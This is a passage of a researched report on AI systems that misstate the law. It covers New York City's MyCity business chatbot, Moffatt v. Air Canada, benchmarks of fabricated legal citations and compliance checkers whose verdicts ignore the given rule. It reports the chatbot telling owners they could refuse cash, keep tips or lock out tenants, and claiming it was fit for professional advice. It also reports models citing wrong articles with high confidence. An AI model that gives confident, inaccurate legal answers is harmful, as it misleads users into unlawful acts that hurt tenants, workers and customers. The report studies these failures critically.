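The true claim that Ellison sued GoodLeap in March 2024 and the false claim that he sued Wolf River that month both contain a person, a company and a date, all of which can properly appear in a reply. To tell them apart, a check has to compare the whole claim with the court record or the attorney general's announcement, which names GoodLeap but not Wolf River. There is no such announcement to compare in Holmen's case, so a cautious system would have to avoid making such a serious accusation without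 a source.

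## New York City's chatbot that misstated the law to businesses

From autumn 2023 to February 2026, New York City ran a chatbot that sometimes advised business owners to break the law. It invented rules, telling restaurants, for example, that they could refuse cash, which a city law forbids.

### What the city built

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together in one portal. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023) offered business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" on topics including complying with regulations and avoiding fines.

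The city used a commercial model instead of training its own. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024) lists Microsoft's Azure AI service and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and names Nuvalence as the contractor that implemented the chatbot. The chatbot's answers cited the city's business pages, which is consistent with retrieval-augmented generation. An answer could therefore draw on those pages or on what the model had learned about American law in training.

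### What the tests found

The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, reported the first systematic tests of the chatbot in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published on 29 March 2024 with two local partners, The City and Documented. Reporters asked questions a landlord or shop owner might ask and compared the answers with the law. Rosalind Black, housing director at Legal Services NYC, then ran her own tests and found more errors, including the one about lockouts described below.

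| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law passed in 2020 |
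| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |

The chatbot correctly told one reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, all ten got the false answer. An owner who asked twice to be safe would probably have got the same wrong answer both times. Quartz, a business news site, also asked the chatbot and got the right answer.

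The errors continued after the story came out. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes answers suggesting that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or not disclosing a pregnancy. The chatbot also answered that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and recommended telling the customers.

It is hard to know whether anyone acted on this advice. The head of a restaurant association told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to errors, but an owner who noticed the errors is unlikely to have acted on them.

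### How official sources can still produce a false rule

A system that searches official pages can misstate a rule in several ways. The search may miss the right page because the question uses different words or the page isn't in the index. The model then answers from less relevant passages and what it learned in training. Even with the right page in its context, the model may drop a condition or an exception when it shortens the text. The model may also answer as if a false assumption in the question were true. For example, "How much of my staff's tips can I keep?" assumes that an employer can keep some of them.

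The city does not seem to have published records of which passages the chatbot retrieved, so any explanation of a particular answer is partly conjecture. The best-supported explanation is that relevant pages were missing from the chatbot's sources. The Markup found that answers often came without links. Microsoft told the Associated Press that it was working with the city to make sure outputs were "grounded on the city's official documentation", which suggests that some were not. The chatbot's page described its source as information from the Department of Small Business Services, and a rule about tenants may well have been on another agency's site. Quartz found the voucher rule on the city's website, but that page may not have been among the 2,000 pages.

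If the right page was missing, the model probably answered based on what is usual in the United States. That could explain the wrong answers about housing vouchers and cash, because federal law generally lets private landlords refuse vouchers and does not require shops to take cash, while New York is stricter on both. It would not explain the answer about tips, because federal law also forbids employers to keep their workers' tips.

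The chatbot may have made some of its other errors by leaving out the conditions on a rule. It told Black that there were no restrictions on residential rents, which is true of many New York apartments but false for the large number that are rent-stabilised. Its answer about tips may be a garbled version of the rule that lets some employers count tips towards the minimum wage. These explanations are guesses based on the wording of the answers.

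The chatbot seems to have accepted the assumption in the cheese question. But a habit of agreeing cannot explain the voucher error, because the question was whether landlords *had* to accept vouchers, and agreeing would have given the right answer. A tester could check for this habit by asking both "Must I accept vouchers?" and "May I refuse vouchers?" If a model answers yes to both, its answers depend on the wording of the question rather than on a rule.

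### The city's defence and its disclaimers

The city kept the chatbot online. Adams acknowledged that it was "wrong in some areas" and argued that new technology improved by having its problems found in public use. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that got better over time. A spokesperson, Leslie Brown, said the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers. She also told Engadget, in *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), that the site clearly marked it as a pilot and encouraged users to double-check its answers.

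Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington pointed out that people place a different level of trust in government. The comparison with MapQuest is weak because a driver soon notices a wrong turn, whereas an employer may learn of a wrong legal answer only from a fine or a lawsuit.

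Before the investigation, the chatbot's page told visitors that it was "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note added that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of publication, the city described it more prominently as a beta product and told people not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. In *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, The Markup reports that it asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and the chatbot said yes. The warning was on the web page but presumably not in the model's context.

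The disclaimer also conflicted with the chatbot's purpose. The city had launched the chatbot to help business owners comply with regulations, and whether a restaurant must accept cash, for example, is a legal question. Telling users to check the links was reasonable advice, but they could not follow it when an answer had no links.

### The Comptroller's audit

The city added articles from 311, its general helpline, to the chatbot's content in March 2025, and by the end of that year it had switched the chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December, found that the chatbot was still unreliable.

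When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Small changes in wording could also change the result. A question about a summer camp "for kid 5 year old" failed, while "for 5 year old kid" worked, and even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could make a difference. The auditors warned that this sensitivity to wording might particularly affect people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

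The technology office's own review covered 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. It had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. The chatbot was not much use as a business helpline because it refused questions about business licences.

The office replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors found that the office had calculated this rate by dividing by the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions asked. Based on questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 would have ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

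The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, while the office divided the negative ratings by all the questions and got about 2%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, and a landlord who is wrongly told that he can refuse vouchers may well like the answer and rate it positively.

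### The closure

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and soon named the chatbot as a possible saving at a press conference about the city's $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes him calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. That is about 0.004% of the gap, which he conceded the saving would not close. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, but the cost of running it is unclear. A member of Mamdani's transition team had suggested cutting the chatbot after seeing press coverage of its errors.

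By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) confirms that the chatbot closed that month. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July that Mamdani had kept his promise to get rid of it, though city agencies still use other AI tools.

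The city's Department of Youth and Community Development has a simpler chatbot that gives preset answers. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) reports that it averages 2,100 requests a day, nearly as many as the MyCity chatbot got in two months. Los Angeles also used chatbots without language models and closely curated their content. A chatbot with preset answers cannot invent a rule, but its answers can still be wrong if their author made a mistake or the policy has changed. One of these errors may explain the best-known legal case about a chatbot that stated a false rule.

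### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated this policy.

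British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in February 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

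Rivers found all five. The duty came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

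The decision has little force as precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today notes, and courts are free to ignore it. Hedley (2024) told fellow legal scholars, in an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, that it was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman is more positive. His *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

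Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so a company with a well-drafted contract might do better. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt's conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the airline later said it had noted the misleading words so that it could update the chatbot. Both facts suggest that an employee had written the chatbot's answer in advance. The case is therefore a doubtful example of hallucination, although Rivers's reasoning about websites would also apply to a language model.

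Rivers ruled that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he did not say how much care, or what testing, would have been enough. This matters more for language models, because even a careful company cannot rule out every false answer.

### Who would pay in New York

Kevin Kim, the city's small business commissioner, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel in March 2024. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning that the city must not lose the public's trust.

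A business owner who followed the city's advice would probably have had a weaker claim than Moffatt. The city was not selling anything, and American courts are generally reluctant to hold a government to its employees' mistaken advice. The disclaimers would also have counted against the owner. Nothing in Rivers's decision suggests that Air Canada had warned customers about its chatbot, whereas New York eventually made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. The city's position was weakest just after The Markup's report, when the city knew of specific false answers that the chatbot was still giving.

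A chatbot's invented rule is also harder to compensate for when it concerns the law. Air Canada could simply pay the refund its chatbot had described. But if a landlord relied on New York's chatbot and turned away a tenant with a voucher, the city could not make that refusal legal. The tenant, who never saw the chatbot, would lose the apartment, and the landlord could be liable for discrimination despite having asked the city first.

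In October 2026 the Mamdani administration proposed a rule that would require companies to disclose their use of automated customer service, let customers talk to a person, and avoid giving incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The rule is aimed at businesses, so it apparently would not have covered the city's own chatbot.

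## Invented article numbers in answers about data protection law

The reporters who tested New York's chatbot showed that it stated false rules, but they didn't measure how often. Researchers use benchmarks to measure this, and the results depend heavily on the law and the model. In July 2026, three models cited the wrong article in most of their answers to simple questions about a Saudi law. In tests published that November, the best model cited Thai law from memory more than 6,000 times without inventing a section.

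### A benchmark on two laws

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, compared models' knowledge of the GDPR with their knowledge of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. Both laws cover consent, data breaches and transfers abroad. A vast number of web pages discuss the GDPR. The Saudi law is newer and has 43 articles, one of which is empty because an amendment repealed it.

Alrajeh prepared 60 questions about each law and put every question in both Arabic and English:

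| Kind of question | Number per law | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24 | Which article of the Saudi law governs transfers abroad? | Article 29 |
| Yes or no | 18 | Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern breach notification? | No |
| Trap | 18 | Which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach? | None |

Half of the yes-or-no questions match an article with its real subject. Article 20 of the GDPR, for example, is about moving one's data to another provider. The other half are false-premise questions, which contain a wrong assumption that the model should reject. The traps have no correct article, and some concern invented figures, such as a five-year limit on keeping data or fixed compensation of €500.

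The models answered from memory, without a search tool or the text of the law. A program compared their answers with a key that one expert had checked against the official texts. An answer counted as a fabrication if it cited an existing article that does not govern the matter, an article number that does not exist, or the repealed article. Agreeing with a false premise counted as a separate kind of error. Every prompt let the model reply that there was no such article or that it was unsure. If a model abstained when a correct article existed, the program marked the answer as incorrect but not as a fabrication.

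### Wrong articles for the Saudi law

| Model | Direct questions right, GDPR | Direct questions right, Saudi law | All questions right, GDPR | All questions right, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 100% | 13% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 94% | 7% | 91% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 40% | 93% | 46% |

The models fabricated a citation in 60–77% of their answers to direct questions about the Saudi law. Gemini did best, but whenever it failed to cite the right article, it cited a wrong one instead of abstaining.

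The language of the questions made no consistent difference, although Alrajeh had expected the models to do worse in Arabic. GPT-OSS got 64% of the Arabic questions right and 55% of the English ones, while the other two models did slightly better in English. On the traps, the models fabricated in 30% of the English answers and 31% of the Arabic ones.

The most likely explanation is that the models saw far more text about the GDPR in training, which fits Kalai and colleagues' theory of rare facts. The models also seem to have learned roughly how the Saudi law is laid out, but not the exact article numbers. About 40% of the wrong citations on answerable Saudi questions were within three articles of the right one, whereas random wrong guesses would be that close at most about 14% of the time. The models also repeated a few wrong citations, including Article 13, on what to tell people when collecting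 their data, which they wrongly cited 12 times.

Some errors may come from an outdated version of the law. According to DataGuidance, a legal research service, the repealed Article 32 originally concerned an electronic portal. If a model described the portal, Alrajeh's program would count that as a fabrication, even though the description came from the old law. The models gave Article 32 some content in two of four answers.

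The models' average stated confidence was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers. They gave 91% of the fabrications a confidence of at least 0.8, so discarding every answer below 0.8 would have caught only about eight of the 90 fabrications. Most of the fabrications cited real articles, so a tool that verifies citations has to compare the claim with the article's text, not just check that the article exists.

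The sample is small because limits on free accounts let Alrajeh collect only 372 of the 720 planned answers. Gemini gave 55 of these, and its 40% figure probably rests on about ten answers. The gap in accuracy between the two laws is still too wide for the small sample to explain. For Nemotron, the 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy was 82–94% on the GDPR and 18–39% on the Saudi law.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Alrajeh used free services because small companies and public offices in the region rely on them, and ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. Much stronger models were available by July 2026, so the figures describe what a user of free tools might get.

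### A deadline that is not in the statute

The traps about deadlines had the highest fabrication rate in the benchmark. In the example above, the model has to name the article of the Saudi law that sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach. The GDPR might well lead a model to answer as if such an article existed, because Article 33 of the GDPR contains both the duty to notify the regulator and the 72-hour limit. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Arabia publishes guidance on data breach notification* points out that the Saudi deadline is similar to the GDPR's.

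In Saudi Arabia, however, the duty to report a data breach and the 72-hour deadline are in different documents. Article 20 of the statute requires organisations to report a breach "in accordance with the Regulations" but gives no number of hours (see MISA's government copy, *Personal Data Protection Law*, 2025). The deadline is in Article 24 of the implementing regulations, reproduced in CISO2CISO's *PDPL Implementing Regulation Personal Data Protection Law* (2023). A summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia issues Implementing Regulations to the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023), also attributes the deadline to the regulations.

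A model could answer the question in several ways:

| Answer | Score | What the reader finds there |
|---|---|---|
| No article of the statute sets it | Correct | – |
| Article 20 of the statute | Fabrication | The duty to report, without a deadline |
| Article 24 of the statute | Fabrication | Rules on credit data |
| Article 57 of the statute | Fabrication | Nothing, since the statute has 43 articles |

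The models fabricated a citation in six of nine answers to traps of this kind, which is a very small sample. Some errors would do more harm than others. A company that believed the deadline was in Article 20 would still report on time, and anyone who looked up the article would find a reference to the regulations. But someone who looked up Article 24 of the statute would find nothing about breaches and might conclude that there was no deadline.

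At least one other trap has a debatable answer. Alrajeh treats the right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another provider, as missing from the Saudi law. But Article 4 lets people request their data "in a readable and clear format". The law firm Simmons & Simmons likens this to portability in *10 things to note from the changes to the Saudi Data Protection*, and DataGuidance found it unclear whether the drafters intended such a right. An answer that cited Article 4 would therefore be defensible. This ambiguity could affect a few trap answers but none of the direct questions.

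### From memory to retrieval

*Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (Varga, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Dahl and colleagues that models answering from memory hallucinated on 58–88% of questions about American case law. Vendors of legal software turned to retrieval, but Magesh and colleagues tested such products and still found hallucinations in 17–33% of cases, according to *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026). The two ranges come from different questions and models, so the drop between them does not measure the effect of retrieval.

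Choi and colleagues tested this more directly by giving three older models essay questions from the Japanese bar exam, with and without the relevant statutes. A law graduate checked every law and precedent the models mentioned. When the prompt included sample answers but no statutes, 30.8% of the mentions by OpenAI's o3 were false, and adding the statutes reduced this to 22.8%. For Claude 3 Opus the share fell from 17.6% to 5.1%, but for GPT-4o it hardly changed. A legally trained researcher had picked the statutes by hand, so poor search results cannot explain the remaining errors. Some of those errors concerned precedents, which the added texts did not cover.

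### One unsupported claim among eighteen

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli examined eight systems that answer legal questions using retrieved text in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026). They combined four models with two search methods: BM25, which matches words, and E5, which matches meaning. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR in English and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code in French.

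The researchers split each answer into claims, the smallest factual statements that can be checked separately. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

Long answers can make these two rates look very different. With BM25, GPT-5 made an average of 17.9 claims in each answer about the GDPR, and only 1.5% of them were hallucinated. Small risks add up over many claims, as they do over many messages from an assistant with stored memories. If each of 18 claims has an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one in the answer is 1 − (1 − 0.015)^18, or about 24%. The observed answer-level rate was 20.1%. The same calculation for some of the other systems gives these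 results for the GDPR:

| System | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate, observed | Answer-level rate if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 19% |
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 60% |

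GPT-4's claims were twice as likely to be unsupported, but it made fewer of them, so the first two systems had the same answer-level rate. For the same product, a vendor could accurately quote the claim-level rate of 1.5% and a critic the answer-level rate of 20.1%. The answer-level rate matters more to somebody who acts on a whole answer.

The observed rate is mostly below the calculated one because errors tend to occur together. GPT-5 with BM25 gave 30 answers with at least one unsupported claim, and 15 of them had more than one. If errors were independent, only about one in eight would have more than one. An answer based on the wrong passage, or on none, probably contains several errors.

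Of the two search methods, GPT-5 did better with BM25 and GPT-4 with E5. Das and colleagues also had a legal expert write 142 new questions, half of them about the GDPR. On those, GPT-4 with E5 had an answer-level rate of 4.2%, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5 with BM25. The ranking of the better systems therefore depends a good deal on the questions.

Das and colleagues also calculated stricter rates that count only contradicted claims, but these are hard to trust. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, they report that 8.3% of answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, but that 16.6% contained a contradicted one. The second group should be part of the first, so they probably checked the claims against different texts for each rate. They leave expert review of the hallucination labels to future work.

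Retrieval did not remove every unsupported claim from the answers of these models, which were all at least a year old. The study cannot show how much retrieval helps, because none of the systems also answered without it.

### Questions with a false premise

Systems with retrieval can also accept a wrong assumption in a question, as New York's chatbot apparently did when asked about the nibbled cheese. Das and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

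The original benchmark had only eight false-premise questions about the GDPR, and GPT-5 with BM25 answered all of them without a hallucination. The expert's new set had 26, and the same system hallucinated on eight of them (30.8%), compared with 15.6% of the general research questions in that set. All six systems tested on the new GDPR questions did worse on false premises than on general research. The pattern was less consistent for the civil code, where GPT-4 did slightly better on false premises.

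Alrajeh measured a narrower version of the same weakness with yes-or-no questions. The models confirmed 58% of the true pairings of article and subject but also 19% of the false ones, so they had some knowledge of which pairings were right. A user can partly avoid the problem by asking "Does the GDPR require a public registry?" instead of "How does it require one?", but someone with a false belief about the law seldom knows to do that.

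### The newest models on Thai law

The best evidence on recent models comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, November 2026) reports results for 33 models on 500 cases decided by Thai courts. Each model had to say how the court would rule and cite the statute sections it relied on. A program looked up the cited sections in a collection of Thai statutes and counted a citation as invented if the law did not exist or had no such section. It left out citations that could not be checked against the collection, such as those to some ministerial regulations.

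From memory alone, the models varied enormously:

| Model | Invented citations |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

About four fifths of the invented citations were to laws that do not exist, and the rest were to nonexistent sections of real laws.

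The models then answered again with a tool that searched the law in force at the time of each case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the rate of invented citations in this setting depends on whether the model searches. The rate was at or near zero for all 13 proprietary models and for two open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from DeepSeek. Qwen3-8B and OpenThai 2.0 Legal had the same tool but never used it, and they invented about 19% of their citations.

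The models that ignored the tool were also among the weakest, so ability could explain the difference. But searching itself seems to help, since GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal invented 11.1% of its citations from memory but almost none when it searched, at about 16 searches per case. For the strongest models, searching could hardly reduce a rate that was already almost zero.

These results do not directly contradict Alrajeh's. Most of the fabrications in the Saudi benchmark cited a real article unrelated to the question, and the Thai program would not have counted those. The models also differ greatly in ability. Nemotron 3 Super, one of the three models Alrajeh tested, scored 2.05 out of 10 from memory in the Thai test, compared with 7.40 for Claude Fable 5.1. The best models may well know the Saudi law better than Alrajeh's three, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

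### Real citations that do not support the answer

A model can cite the wrong section without inventing one. In the Thai test, the proprietary models with the search tool cited 69–88% of the sections the court had relied on, but only 36–61% of the sections they cited were ones the court had used. Many of the extra sections came from the same acts and may have been relevant.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test whether a source justifies the specific claim it is cited for. In their example, someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could answer yes and cite the rule that gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases. That rule exists and concerns appeals, but the next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake would only make the user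 hurry, but telling someone they have 60 days when they have 30 could make them miss the deadline.

The correct answer also depends on which version of the law applies. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cited a law that had since changed. In one 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that read the current text answered that she could claim.

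To measure this effect, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the sections that each court had used, first in the version in force at the time and then in the current one. Where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10. The score for citing the right sections hardly changed, because the section numbers were still correct. A check on article numbers would therefore miss such errors. When asked about current obligations, a model may instead repeat a rule that an amendment has replaced.

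### Whether regulatory wording causes fabrication

Varga suggests instead that regulatory language in a question itself encourages models to invent sources. The main evidence is that models fabricated 56.8% of their sources when the question concerned regulatory compliance, compared with 37.6% for a factual question about the same companies. If the wording were responsible, people could get more reliable answers by rephrasing their questions.

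Varga asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o seven questions about each of 100 Hungarian companies and required a link or document number in every answer. Neither model had web search. A program then tried to open every link.

The seven questions differ in much more than wording. The regulatory question was about proceedings, fines or compliance obligations in the past three years, while the factual one was about the company's registration. Every company has a registration, but many have probably never been fined, so there was often no genuine source to find for the regulatory question. That alone could explain the gap. The question about data protection or cybersecurity audits also concerned compliance, yet it had the lowest rate, 26.0%. To isolate the effect of wording, Varga would have had to ask for the same fact about the same company in both regulatory and neutral language.

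Varga also defined fabrication very broadly, counting every link that failed to open. Only about half of the failures were "page not found" errors, and even those can come from a page that has moved. In another 16%, the website refused or rejected the request, which may happen to an automated visitor even when the page exists. Varga acknowledges that the rates are therefore an upper limit on missing pages. However, a working link counted as real even if the page did not support the claim. Claude supplied 91% of the links, so the results mostly describe one model.

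Varga is affiliated with Neural Awareness in Budapest, and the paper promotes a method for auditing how AI systems describe companies. If the firm sells such audits, it would benefit from alarming results. Varga has released the data and code, so other researchers can recheck the links.

Alrajeh's results also count against the idea. Every question in that benchmark was regulatory, and the models still answered 94–100% of the direct GDPR questions correctly. How well a model has learned the subject seems to matter far more than whether the question sounds official.

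Varga's observation about the "page not found" links is more convincing. Just over half of them pointed to the real websites of Hungary's competition authority, data protection authority, central bank and courts. The models had apparently learned what the address of an official decision looks like and made up the rest. A reader who recognised the regulator's address might believe that a company had been through proceedings that never took place.

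## Compliance checkers whose verdicts do not depend on the rule

A compliance checker is software that takes a document and a rule and returns a verdict, "complies" or "violates". An auditor might use one on a supplier's security policy, or a broker on its own advertisements. Many checkers now run on language models. Unlike an invented article number, a bare verdict gives the reader nothing to look up. It can also be correct even if the rule had no effect on it.

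### Invented and missed violations

Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, describe a checker they tried out at one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms. It covers 240 questions drawn from regulatory guidelines, such as whether a company's procedures assign staff to respond to security incidents. For each question, the software fetches the most relevant passages from the company's documents. A language model then answers that the company complies, that it does not, or that there is no evidence.

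A checker can report a violation in a compliant document or miss a real one. If a customer or regulator runs the checker, a false report mostly harms the accused company, which may lose a contract or have to prove that it did nothing wrong. If a company checks its own documents, a false report wastes staff time. A missed violation first harms the people the rule protects, such as patients whose records are left unsecured, and the company may later be fined.

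Some of the invented violations at the Big Four firm involved vendors that met a requirement through their cloud provider. The firm's analysts accepted this, but the checker marked the vendors as non-compliant because they did not meet the requirement themselves. Roman and colleagues reduced such errors by adding worked examples to the prompt.

They also counted "no evidence" as a violation, reasoning that a compliant vendor can usually document its compliance. GPT-4, the best of the four models in the final comparison, had 85% recall and 72% precision, which works out to 64 of 75 failures found and 25 false flags. The checker cut the reviewers' manual work by about 60%.

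Treating missing evidence as a violation is risky when the search works badly. In an early test with passages of only 200 characters, the checker found relevant text for about 22% of the questions, although the documents contained it for about 80%. If every gap had counted as a violation, the checker would have reported most of those search failures as violations.

### Verdicts without a rule

Precision and recall do not show whether the rule affected the verdict. In October 2026, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this by changing the rule while leaving the case alone. Suppose a company reports a data breach after 48 hours. The three changes would look like this:

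| Change | Rule given to the model | Verdict that follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Companies must report a breach within 72 hours | Complies |
| Deleted | (nothing) | None possible |
| Swapped | Payment firms must verify their customers' identity | Rule does not apply |
| Negated | Companies must not report a breach within 72 hours | Violates |

The researchers used 20 domains, including the GDPR, US health privacy law, money-laundering rules and the policies of Reddit and OpenAI. They gave five models the same 200 cases from each domain, except the smallest, which had 146. About half the cases were violations, and the correct answers came from regulatory enforcement texts.

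Their measure is called output compliance sensitivity. Let V(d, R) be the model's verdict on document d under rule R, and let R′ be the altered rule. For each case,

sensitivity = 1 if V(d, R′) ≠ V(d, R), and 0 otherwise

The average over all cases is the share of verdicts that changed. If the new verdicts were unrelated to the old ones, about half would change.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Changed by deleting | Changed by swapping | Changed by negating |
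|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Across all five models, deleting the rule changed 5.3% of the verdicts. Mistral and Qwen became slightly more accurate without the rule.

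The prompt allowed only "Compliant" or "Non-compliant", so a model could not answer that the rule was missing or irrelevant. When the rule was deleted or swapped, any verdict was therefore a guess, which makes those results hard to interpret. Negation is a fairer test because reversing an obligation should reverse many verdicts, but it changed at most 13.5% of them.

Meta trained Llama Guard to detect 14 categories of harmful content, such as violent crime. The researchers replaced its list of categories with the regulatory rule. It then classified more than 98% of the cases as compliant, missing nearly all the violations. This gives a score of about 50% when half the cases are violations. The model probably failed because the task did not match its training, so the result is mainly a warning against using a ready-made safety filter to check regulatory compliance.

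### Cases that need no rule

Low sensitivity does not prove that a model ignores rules, because many cases are easy to judge without a rule. If a hospital clerk sells patients' records to a stranger, few people would need to read the health privacy law to call it a violation. A model may also have learned the GDPR in training, and deleting the rule from the prompt does not remove it from the weights. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that their case descriptions probably contain clues to the answers.

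The researchers tested this objection with a "rule-necessity control". For each model, they selected the cases it judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2–5% of the total. Swapping the rule in these cases changed 73–78% of the verdicts, compared with 8–12% overall. The researchers conclude that models follow the rule closely when they need it to judge correctly.

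That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The test used only cases where removing the right rule changed the verdict. Swapping in another rule also removes the right one, so a high rate of changed verdicts was to be expected. When the new verdicts were shuffled at random among the cases to estimate the rate expected by chance, 67–72% still differed from the original ones. Only Llama 3.1 8B had a rate clearly above its chance level.

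Negating the rule in these cases changed only 33–52% of the verdicts. The samples are small, at 31 to 53 cases per model, and negating a rule does not always reverse the correct verdict. Still, the verdicts seem to depend more on whether the right rule is present than on what it requires.

A high accuracy score therefore cannot show that a checker would apply a rule that differs from what the model learned in training. This matters for local rules, a company's own policies and recent amendments. If a regulator shortened the 72-hour deadline to 24 hours, a report after 48 hours would become a violation, but a checker that relied on its training data would still mark it compliant. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that such amendments are common in Thai law.

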